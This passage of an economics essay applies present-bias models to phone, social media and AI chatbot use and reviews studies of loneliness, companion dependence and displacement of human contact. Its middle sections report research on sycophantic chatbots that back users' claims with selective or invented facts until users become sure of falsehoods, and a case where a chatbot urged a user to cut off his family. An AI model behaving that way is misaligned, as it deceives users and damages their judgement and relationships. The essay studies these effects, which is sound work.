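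The second step also depends on a strong assumption, that the limits removed all temptation. People who had them still wanted to cut their phone use by another 9.5%, compared with 15% for people without them. On that evidence, the limits removed less than 40% of the problem. In their appendix, Allcott and colleagues recalculate the result under this and other assumptions:

| Basis of the estimate | Use caused by self-control problems, minutes a day |
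|---|---|
| Effect of the limits, if they removed all temptation (the main estimate) | 47.5 |
| What people would pay for the limits, if they removed all temptation | 61.5 |
| What people would pay for the bonus | 70.5 |
| Effect of the limits, if they removed 38.5% of temptation | 123 |
| What people would pay for the limits, if they removed 38.5% of temptation | 42.7 |

The main estimate is near the low end, and sampling error alone gives it a range of 34 to 75 minutes. The figure of 123 minutes would mean that self-control problems cause 80% of use. That is hard to believe when 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount.

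The estimate based on the bonus is useful because it doesn't depend on how well the limits worked. Given how much people expected to cut down, the bonus should have been worth about $1.94 a day to someone with no self-control problem, but participants valued it at $3.20. Most of them apparently wanted the money, but 24% said they wanted an incentive to use their phones less even if it might pay them less.

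None of these figures is an estimate of β, and the experiment doesn't test whether discounting is hyperbolic, which would require measuring how people's impatience changes with the length of the delay. The waiting times for extending a limit might eventually help. If a two-minute wait is enough to make people stop, the "present" in present bias may last only minutes, rather than the month that Gruber and Köszegi assumed for smokers. The researchers are studying this in separate work.

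### Who has the problem

People vary widely around this average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, more than 60 minutes for 32%, and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

These individual figures depend on how strict each person's own limits were. Someone who set no limit appears to have almost no problem, so the 22% may include fully naive users as well as people who are content with their use.

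The participants also weren't typical. Fewer than 1% of people who saw the ads clicked on them. The study also took place early in the pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more. Adjusting the sample to look more like American adults raises the main estimate slightly, to 52 minutes, but can't correct for whatever makes a person join such a study. The brief adds that short-video feeds have grown enormously since 2020.

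### Does using a limit prove a self-control problem?

Whether people set limits on their phone use depends heavily on how they come across the option. Only 5% of people in the first survey in *Digital Addiction* already used an app to limit their phone use. The study then asked people what limits they would like, showed them how to set them and encouraged them to do so, and 89% set limits. The people and their phones were much the same in both cases, so the difference can't mainly reflect how many had self-control problems.

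In *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, Acland and Chow (2018) offered voluntary limits to players of an online game, and about 25% used them. These players had previously played longer and more often than the rest, which fits the theory. Offering the limits made sessions 2.8% shorter and 6.1% less frequent, but people kept playing the game for 5.5% more weeks. Multiplying these averages gives only about 4% less play overall, which a developer might accept in return for keeping its players longer.

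People may also use a limit to please the researchers, or because they chose carelessly. Carrera and colleagues raise this objection in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, drawing on one-off offers of an unfamiliar contract. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for weeks, and that people who set strict limits also tended to value the bonus highly and to report more signs of addiction. But some of these links are weak. The correlation between what people would pay for the limits and their addiction questionnaire score was only 0.08.

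A person might also want a limit because resisting temptation is tiring, even if they would resist it without one. That is still a self-control problem in one sense, but it doesn't cause extra use.

These objections suggest that take-up overstates the problem, but take-up can also understate it. Ek and Samahita (2023) found that more people ask for too little commitment than for too much, and that asking for too little leads to larger total losses. Careless choices alone wouldn't produce that imbalance. Choosing a commitment device also doesn't show that it will help. John presents evidence in *When Commitment Fails* that people often pick the wrong device and can end up worse off.

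When someone keeps an inconvenient limit for 12 weeks, a self-control problem is the most likely reason. The share of people who set limits, whether 5% or 89%, is much weaker evidence of how common the problem is.

### Whether people were better off

Both treatments made people less likely to report losing sleep over their phones or using them for longer than intended. The bonus improved an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. The limits had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Neither clearly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

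The loss from overuse is also small in monetary terms. Allcott and colleagues put it at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would pay for the limits. The loss can be this small even when a third of someone's use is excessive, because many of the extra minutes are only slightly worse than what the person would have done instead. But this estimate includes only harms that users already recognise, since people wouldn't set limits or pay to prevent harms they hadn't noticed.

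Deactivation experiments can pick up such harms, because they measure how people feel after time away, whether or not those people expected to feel better. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) had people leave Facebook for four weeks. According to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), which reviews such studies, the researchers compared 580 people who left with 1,081 who didn't. Those who left spent more time with friends and family and watched more television. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and they used Facebook much less after the experiment ended. Their habit may have weakened, or they may have discovered that they didn't miss it.

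A much larger experiment, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), found smaller effects. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. The researchers offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. They then asked participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

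The extra five weeks away improved mood by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. It was larger among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

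Phone tracking helps explain why the effects were so small. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram with other apps, not with time offline.

*Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a review in *Scientific Reports* which found that giving up social media made people feel neither better nor worse. This finding may be compatible with an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small for most trials to detect.

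Even if leaving improves people's mood slightly, staying isn't necessarily a mistake. People also use these platforms for news, entertainment and keeping in touch, and three questions about mood don't measure what those are worth to them.

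## Which harms from AI assistants does the model predict?

The social media experiments mostly measured time that people wished they had spent differently. An assistant that converses with its users could cause other harms, such as a lost friendship or a ruinous decision, but present bias would explain only some of them. It helps to identify those before looking at the evidence, because afterwards it is easy to blame almost any bad outcome on weak self-control.

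### Conditions for a narrow internality

Present bias can lead people into serious harm that they know about when five conditions hold:

1. The benefit is immediate.
2. The cost comes later.
3. The cost falls on the user.
4. The cost builds up in small steps.
5. The user could foresee the cost.

The timing of a cost matters because β discounts only what comes later. It also matters who bears the cost, because a cost to somebody else is an externality. Foresight here means only knowing that the cost exists, so naive users can have it.

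A single choice can do harm, but the damage is limited unless it builds up over many small choices. A user with β = 0.6 opens the app only if the evening's benefit is more than 60% of the later harm, so the net loss from any one choice is less than 40% of that harm. Hardly anyone would knowingly give up a marriage for one pleasant chat, but a user can lose one over a few hundred evenings on the app.

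*Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) models the build-up of a habit with the kind of stock that Becker and Murphy used. Suppose each evening with a chatbot adds one unit to the stock, 95% of the stock carries over to the next day, and every unit lowers the user's wellbeing by 0.1 a day. One evening then does 0.1 of harm the next day, slightly less each day after, and 2 in total. A user with β = 0.6 gives this future harm only 60% of its weight and counts it as 1.2, so an evening worth 1.5 seems worthwhile but leaves them 0.5 worse off.

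After three months of such evenings, the stock is close to its ceiling of 20 units, and the user loses 2 a day in exchange for a pleasure worth 1.5. But skipping one evening improves the next day by only 0.1, which is easy to miss. The money-machine players also did worse when each choice's effect was spread thinly over later choices.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists the long-run effects chatbots may have and explains why each is hard to see in a single session. The table applies the five conditions to seven possible harms, drawn partly from that list.

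| Possible harm | When the cost lands | On whom | Can the user see it coming? | Does the narrow model cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time and sleep | The same night and the next day | The user | Yes, from experience | Yes |
| Displaced human contact | Over months or years | The user and their friends | Mostly, though one missed call seems harmless | Yes, for the user's share |
| Emotional dependence | When the user tries to stop | The user | Partly | Partly, with habit formation |
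| Lost skill | When the user has to work unaided | Mainly the user | Partly | Partly |
| Distorted judgement | When a decision goes wrong, if the user ever finds out | The user and often others | Rarely | No, only the broad sense applies |
| Harm to partners and friends | At any time | Other people | Sometimes | No, it is an externality |
| Acute crisis, such as delusion or self-harm | Often within weeks or months | The user and their family | Hardly ever | No |

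### Where present bias fits

Lost time and sleep meet every condition of the model. Displaced contact with friends nearly does, because most people know that friendships need attention and that one missed call does little damage. A loss of social skills is harder to foresee. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people who get used to a frictionless companion may become less able to handle compromise and conflict with other humans. A user might start to find friends more tiring without connecting this to the chatbot.

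Emotional dependence involves habit formation, which O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish from an internality. Past use causes a negative internality if it makes a person worse off whatever they do today, and it forms a habit if it makes the product harder to go without. Cheesecake can harm people without forming a habit, while an addictive product causes a negative internality and also forms a habit.

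Quitting is also easy to put off. Suppose that giving up a companion causes a user 3 units of discomfort on the first night and makes each of the next 100 days better by 1 unit. With β = 0.6, quitting tonight is worth −3 + 0.6 × 100 = 57, but quitting tomorrow looks slightly better, at 0.6 × (99 − 3) = 57.6. A naive user therefore decides to quit tomorrow, and decides the same the next night, even though three days of benefits would make up for the discomfort. A sophisticated user realises that one delay will lead to another, and would rather quit tonight than wait more than two nights. Guilt could make the first night harder. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes users of the app Replika who felt ashamed of "abandoning" their companions.

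It is less clear whether people can foresee becoming dependent. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) links addiction to projection bias, which also appeared in the social media experiment. Someone trying a companion app for the first time may expect it to be as easy to leave in six months as it is today.

People may also start using an AI assistant during a bad period. O'Donoghue and Rabin studied temporary temptations, such as those that follow a divorce or a death. They found that these temptations could start an addiction in anyone, but that the addiction severely harmed only naive people, who might never quit.

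Lost skill fits the model less well. A student who lets an assistant write their essays saves effort immediately but loses practice, and most students know that practice matters. But the skill fades through disuse, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, so the loss isn't noticeable in any single session. The essays also stay good for as long as the assistant is available. If it is always available, losing the skill may never harm the student, just as few people suffer from no longer remembering phone numbers.

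### How flattery hides its own cost

If a chatbot keeps someone up late, they still feel tired the next morning and can recognise the harm. The harm is harder to recognise when a chatbot praises a weak business plan and the user invests. The praise also gives them reasons to believe that investing was wise, so they judge the advice using beliefs that it helped to form.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show that this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true and starts out undecided. The user revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to take account of evidence. Each round of conversation has three steps:

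1. The user voices one of the two claims. The more strongly they believe a claim, the more likely they are to voice it.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks it at random, while a sycophantic reply backs whatever the user just said, with an invented fact if necessary.

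The user assumes that every reply is impartial, so each reported fact shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 (60 ÷ 40). Once the user has heard 12 more facts for the false claim than for the true one, they are over 99% sure that the false claim is true. This happens to half of all users if the chatbot always flatters them, because the outcome depends only on which claim they happened to voice first, but it almost never happens within 100 rounds if the chatbot is impartial.

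Forbidding the chatbot to say anything false helps, but not enough. When the user voices the false claim, a sycophantic chatbot can still support it if at least one of the two true facts favours it, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). An impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40% of the time. So a user who has drifted towards the false claim mostly hears true facts in its favour.

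Warning the user also helps, but only partly. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who knew exactly how the flattery worked and could estimate how often the chatbot did it. Far fewer of them became sure of the false claim than users who weren't warned, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, more did so than with an impartial chatbot. The risk fell with heavier flattery because it was easier to detect. A sycophantic chatbot that could state only true facts misled these users more often than one that could invent facts, probably because selective truth is harder to spot. Mild, accurate flattery may therefore be more dangerous for a careful user than the blatant kind that OpenAI had to withdraw.

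Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion by proof. Suppose each user mentions a hypothesis, chosen according to how strongly they believe it, and the chatbot replies with an example that fits. Write p(h) for the user's belief in a hypothesis h, and p(d) for how likely the user thinks they are to see an example d. Averaged over many users, belief in h after the reply is

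Σ [p(d|h) p(h) ÷ p(d)] × p(d) = p(h)

where the sum runs over all possible examples. The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule. The p(d) outside it is how often the chatbot produces each example, and it equals the p(d) inside because the chatbot takes its examples from the users' own beliefs. The two cancel, so on average users are no closer to the truth than when they started. But if the chatbot keeps producing examples that fit one user's hypothesis, that user becomes more and more certain of it.

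A number game adapted from one by the psychologist Peter Wason shows how this feels to the player. The player sees 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind it. If the player suggests "goes up by two", an agreeable helper offers 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule, that all the numbers are even. An example such as 2-8-14, which fits only the real rule, would have exposed the mistake.

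Neither argument involves impatience. A perfectly patient user (β = 1) gives full weight to every cost they believe in, but if flattery has convinced them that a cost is zero, they ignore it entirely. The ignored cost is an internality only in the broad sense.

Both models leave out everything outside the conversation. A user could discover a mistake by talking to a friend or reading a bank statement, so the argument is strongest for beliefs that are hard to check, such as who is to blame for a quarrel or whether a novel is any good. People also sometimes notice flattery, but this can happen after they have relied on it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one such ChatGPT user, who had been "deeply convinced that my project would be successful" and blamed the chatbot's sycophancy.

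Kirk and colleagues raise the harder problem that a long relationship with an assistant may change what a person values. If the person would judge their own use differently before and after the relationship, O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run perspective can't determine which judgement counts.

### Rare catastrophes and harm to others

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Chandra and colleagues recount that within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and that he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. He came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, but kept using it.

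Present bias does little to explain a crisis like this. Suppose a pleasant evening is worth 10, and one evening in every 100,000 leads to a crisis whose harm is 100,000 on the same scale. The average harm per evening is then 1. A user with β = 0.6 counts 0.6 of that and neglects 0.4. Counting the neglected 0.4 would change hardly anyone's decision, so eliminating present bias would prevent very few crises.

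Those odds are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, finds little evidence so far on how chatbot design affects emotional harm across the population. Users can hardly weigh a risk that researchers haven't measured, and the people most at risk may not know who they are. The model also assumes that the user was thinking clearly the day before and made a better plan then, but someone with a delusion usually still believes it from one day to the next.

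The narrow model also excludes harm to other people. Knox and colleagues sort the harms of AI companions by whether they affect the user, the user's relationships with other people or society as a whole, and only the user's own losses can be internalities. Suppose an evening with a chatbot later causes a loss of 15 for the user and 10 for their partner. A charge of 6 would make a present-biased user choose as a patient one does, but even a patient user may ignore the partner's loss.

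Gruber and Köszegi estimate that smokers mostly harm themselves. With companion chatbots, other people could bear a much larger share of the harm, because when a user stops talking to a friend, the friend loses the friendship too.

### Assistants that people may use too little

Present bias also leads people to do too little of what benefits them later. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention learning as a positive internality, meaning that past effort makes a person better off later. Suppose an hour with an AI tutor that makes the user solve the problems takes 10 units of effort and brings a benefit of 15 later. The day before, a user with β = 0.6 values the hour at 0.6 × 15 − 0.6 × 10 = +3 and plans to do it. When the time comes, the effort counts in full, so the hour is worth 0.6 × 15 − 10 = −1 and the user asks another assistant for the answers instead. An immediate reward of 6 would correct this,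 just as a charge of 6 corrected the evening with the chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that assistants could include deliberate friction, which makes help a little harder to get so that people keep their abilities. A present-biased user might approve of the friction in advance and then switch to an easier assistant at the first difficult problem. Low uptake of a demanding assistant therefore doesn't show that people would benefit little from it.

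Ignorance can also lead people to undervalue criticism. Someone who drops a bad business plan after a frank reply feels the disappointment immediately but never sees the loss they avoided. Even a patient user may therefore rate the frank reply lower than it deserves.

### Testable predictions

The predictions below apply to harms that meet the five conditions, such as lost sleep. They may not hold for flattery, because someone misled by it may use a chatbot as much as they planned, want no limits on their use and still rate it highly months later. If the predictions fail for a particular harm, present bias is probably not the main cause, but the harm may still be real.

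1. People will use engagement-optimised assistants more than they would choose to in advance. To test this, researchers need to ask people how much they want to use an assistant as well as how much they expect to, because sophisticated users expect to exceed their own plans. With a demanding tutor, actual use should fall short of the plan instead.

2. Some users will set limits on their own later use, and some will pay for the chance. Low take-up would not refute the theory, since naive users see no need for limits.

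3. If people cut down for a few weeks, they will use the assistant less for some time afterwards. This follows from habit formation, so present bias could exist even if use returned to normal straight away.

4. People will rate a session higher immediately afterwards than they do once its costs have arrived. Ratings should fall by the next morning if the cost is lost sleep, but perhaps only after months if it is a neglected friendship.

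5. Naive users will lose most over time. Among people with the same β, those who most underestimate their future use should come to the most harm, and they should also be the least likely to ask for a limit. The likeliest exceptions are sophisticated users who expect to get hooked and so give in early.

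## Do AI companions and assistants displace human contact?

Present bias can explain why people neglect their friends for a chatbot only if using chatbots reduces contact with friends. Psychologists call this kind of harm displacement because it comes from what an activity replaces rather than from the activity itself.

An evening with a companion chatbot can displace an evening with friends. An assistant can also displace human contact while taking up hardly any time. Someone who gets a recipe from ChatGPT instead of phoning their mother misses the rest of the conversation. But an assistant that helps someone finish work early may leave them more time for friends, and a companion may only fill hours they would otherwise have spent alone.

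### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested this by paying ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and a control group of 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity rather than company, and only 3.2% of participants' conversations touched on relationships or personal reflection.

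Compared with the control group, the people who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also met more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (by 0.10). In daily reports, the difference between the groups in how many people they dealt with grew over the two weeks. The time they spent working didn't change. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and general well-being didn't improve significantly at either point.

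About 42% of the two-week group said their social lives had improved, and another 42% reported little or no change. Roughly one in five said they had sought out more conversation. About 9% mentioned free time or fewer distractions, and 8% said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI.

Heavier daily users did not gain more from stopping than lighter users, which is evidence against AI displacing time with people hour for hour. The gain was larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time. These results fit AI replacing many small requests for help from other people better than they fit AI replacing whole evenings with them, although people's estimates of their own daily use are rough.

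Uneven dropout is one reason for caution. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, who stood to earn much less. By a rough calculation, the extra people who left the control group would need to have become less lonely by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed to cancel out the effect of 0.10. That seems unlikely, and the estimate changed little when the researchers reweighted the data for dropout. Chance is a more serious worry, because the effect only just passed the usual test of statistical significance.

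Another problem is that loneliness and human contact were self-reported. At the follow-up, the two-week group also reported using AI much less than the control group, by 0.43 standard deviations. But 326 participants shared their ChatGPT records, which showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time. The records don't prove that use had returned to normal, since they cover only one product and only the people willing to share them. Still, they cast some doubt on the other self-reports, because people who have given something up for two weeks may want to believe that doing so helped them. However, people who merely wanted to report an improvement would probably have reported better moods too.

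It is also odd that the effect on loneliness lasted. If AI makes people lonely and the participants went back to using it, the gap should have narrowed. Perhaps they kept up the contacts they had renewed. The rise from 0.10 to 0.16 doesn't need a separate explanation, because the estimates are too imprecise to tell apart.

To join the trial, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who would have wanted more, either because AI was worth more to them or because they felt unable to stop. The trial may therefore have missed people with the worst self-control problems.

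### Fifteen minutes of company

Companion chatbots can also make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) recruited 601 people online in April 2023 and measured their loneliness before and after 15 minutes of one of five activities. Higher scores mean greater loneliness. Some who chatted with an AI thought they were talking to a person.

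| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Chatting with an AI reduced loneliness about as much as chatting with a stranger. The change after watching YouTube was small enough to be due to chance, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The AI was built on a version of GPT-3, which is far weaker than today's models.

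The groups are small because the researchers excluded about half of their recruits for failing a comprehension check. Most of them failed because of one confusing question, and the results held when the researchers included them. The researchers also excluded the 63% who realised that an AI was posing as a human.

In another of their studies, talking to a companion every day for a week reduced people's loneliness throughout. According to *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a summary from the Sasin business school in Bangkok, the relief was temporary and lonelier people gained more. The quality of the conversation matters too. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a chatbot had no effect on loneliness when the researchers instructed it to be useless, and De Freitas and colleagues found that much of the benefit came from feeling heard.

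Participants also underestimated how much the AI would help. Before the chat, they expected it to leave them at 43.6 on a scale of loneliness and disconnection, but afterwards they scored 34.5. This mistake is the opposite of an internality that leads to overuse, because someone who expects little from a companion may never try one and so may miss out on real comfort.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) tested whether this kind of relief accumulates over time. Every day for two weeks, Li and colleagues had 296 first-semester university students either text another first-year student, chat with a supportive AI called Sam or write one sentence in a journal.

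UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person were less lonely at the end of the study. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, relieved bad moods more than journaling did, but left students just as lonely as the journal writers. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were less likely to respond in kind. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they get the chance to care for someone else.

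There are simpler explanations for the difference. According to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026), the student pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, and a fellow student can invite someone to a study group or a party. A third of the students in the human group swapped contact details at the end. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with someone who might become a friend, which put the chatbot at a disadvantage.

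Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with and had plenty of other people around them. Dunn thinks companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. The trial also found no sign that exchanging eight to ten messages a day with the chatbot Sam for two weeks made any of the students lonelier or damaged their social lives.

### Liking less, wanting more

People may keep seeking out a chatbot after the comfort it gives them has faded. Psychologists distinguish between liking, which is the pleasure a thing gives, and wanting, which is the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but wanting can persist without liking, as it does in severe addictions.

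Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for displacement of human contact in a trial with a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or UK politics with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the participants, 89% finished.

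They also varied how relationship-seeking the AI's behaviour was. In Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, they found a pattern of internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing text) associated with joking, displaying emotion, claiming personal experiences and showing interest in the user. Adding this pattern, called a steering vector, made the replies warmer, and subtracting it made them colder. A multiplier, λ, set how much of the vector they added. At 0 the model was unchanged, at +1 they added the full vector, and at −1 they subtracted it. Each participant talked to one of five versions, with λ between −1 and +1.

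After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. A developer who trains a model on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people will go on enjoying its warmth. On average, people found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones.

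The researchers measured wanting by asking people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended, which they call separation distress. This distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. People who had talked to a warm version also ended the month about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. Over the same four weeks, people felt less and less understood by the AI.

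The results look more like the tolerance and habit formation in Becker and Murphy's model, where past use makes a person want more of something but get less out of it. Present bias alone doesn't predict this pattern, because the user should be less tempted as the immediate pleasure of a chat fades relative to its later harms.

Sadness at parting is only an indirect measure of wanting. It rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, and people can be sad to leave something without craving it. The researchers also told participants when to chat, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have chosen to chat more often. At the end, 44% chose to say goodbye to their AI. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a separate trial where people had talked to the AI only once, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials.

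Other trials found little evidence of wanting. Few of Li's students kept chatting with Sam after the study ended. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, although people who saw it as more human reported that it had more influence on how they dealt with others.

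### One in 23

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how liking and wanting changed for each participant, and sorted people into four groups.

| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency, but this figure is weak evidence that large numbers of people are becoming dependent. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would show both by chance if the two changes were unrelated. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting mostly moved together.

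The comparison between warm and cold versions is stronger evidence, because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. The pattern was more common among those who talked to a warm version. The reported "number needed to harm" was 23, meaning that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. That is a difference of 4.3 percentage points, and the reported odds imply a rise from about 21% of people to about 25%. The difference was one in 11, or about 9 points, between people who discussed personal matters with a warm version and people who had a cold version and didn't discuss personal matters.

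"Harm" is a strong word for a pattern in people's ratings, since nobody diagnosed the participants. The figure also compares a warm AI with a cold one, so it doesn't show how many people become dependent from using AI compared with not using it.

Engagingness, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and were lower for both colder and more effusive versions of the AI. The study tested only five levels of warmth, so the true peaks could be somewhat higher or lower. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming warmer. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a λ of about 0.3.

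Users react badly to an AI that tries too hard, much as they disliked the needy and arm-grabbing farewells in the companion-app experiment. But this gives developers no reason to avoid attachment, because a developer who adjusted a model's warmth until users found it most engaging would end up near the level that also makes users saddest to leave.

Talking to a warm AI rather than a cold one for a month made no measurable difference to people's mental health or social lives. On a measure of social health that combined questionnaires on loneliness and social ties, people with warm versions scored 0.04 standard deviations higher than people with cold ones, with a plausible range from 0.02 lower to 0.10 higher. If the extra warmth displaced any human contact, the effect must have been very small. But the trial had no group without an AI, and participants used theirs for at most ten minutes a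 day, which took little time away from friends.

People who discussed personal matters with the AI ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, the politics group had improved and the personal group had stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that the personal conversations did no direct harm but took up time that could have gone to something better. That would be a form of displacement, though this comparison wasn't randomised either.

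### Who turns to a companion

Heavy users of companion chatbots tend to be worse off than other people, but they may have been worse off to begin with. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of the reviews they analysed for the companion app Replika mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of those for ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in *Nature Human Behaviour* which found lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions. They might well have been unhappy without the app.

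*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 people. The researchers varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. An early version of the paper reported some effects of these conditions, but the revised version reported no statistically significant effects on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

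People who used the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever condition they were in. Time spent chatting wasn't randomly assigned, so people having a hard month may have chatted more. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day. Because Fang and colleagues had no group that went without AI, the trial can't show whether using a chatbot was better or worse than not using one.

Following people over time can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that the study used four surveys and that people who felt more emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company. People who increased their use also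 felt more isolated four months later.

The result depends on how the researchers measured loneliness. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness when they used a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected later. This may be because a passing feeling changes more easily within a year than a person's whole social life. The analysis was exploratory, and Folk and Dunn urge caution. A divorce or a move to a new city could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use without one causing the other.

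On this evidence, lonely people clearly turn to AI companions, which explains at least some of the link between companion use and loneliness. It is much less certain whether the companions then make them lonelier.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for displacement more directly, among American users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. The study surveyed 1,182 people, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used the app most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it. They had also come to use it more for companionship and to confide in it more, even after adjusting for how much they did so at the start. Some people apparently come to use the app for companionship without having set out to.

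At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity of use reported 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less of that time went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives the association between heavier use and lower well-being through time with people, which is about 0.02 standard deviations.

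Taken at face value, Zhang and colleagues' estimates attribute only about a quarter of the link between heavier use and lower well-being to reduced contact with people. This doesn't really support their conclusion that reduced contact is the main explanation. After allowing for time with people, heavier use was still associated with well-being about 0.06 lower. This remaining link wasn't statistically significant, but it was measured too imprecisely to conclude that it is zero.

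The first survey also didn't measure time spent with other people, so the study can't show that anyone's social life shrank. People who already saw few friends may have used the app more. Dropout was 63%, mostly because people had left the survey platform. At the first survey, those who later came back had lower well-being and used the app less intensively than those who didn't. The researchers corrected only for differences they could observe.

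A recent decline in how much people talk to each other wouldn't show that chatbots were displacing human contact either, because the decline seems to have begun before chatbots were good at conversation. According to the Association for Psychological Science, recordings of more than 2,000 people suggest that the number of words people speak each day fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019.

### Better than an empty evening

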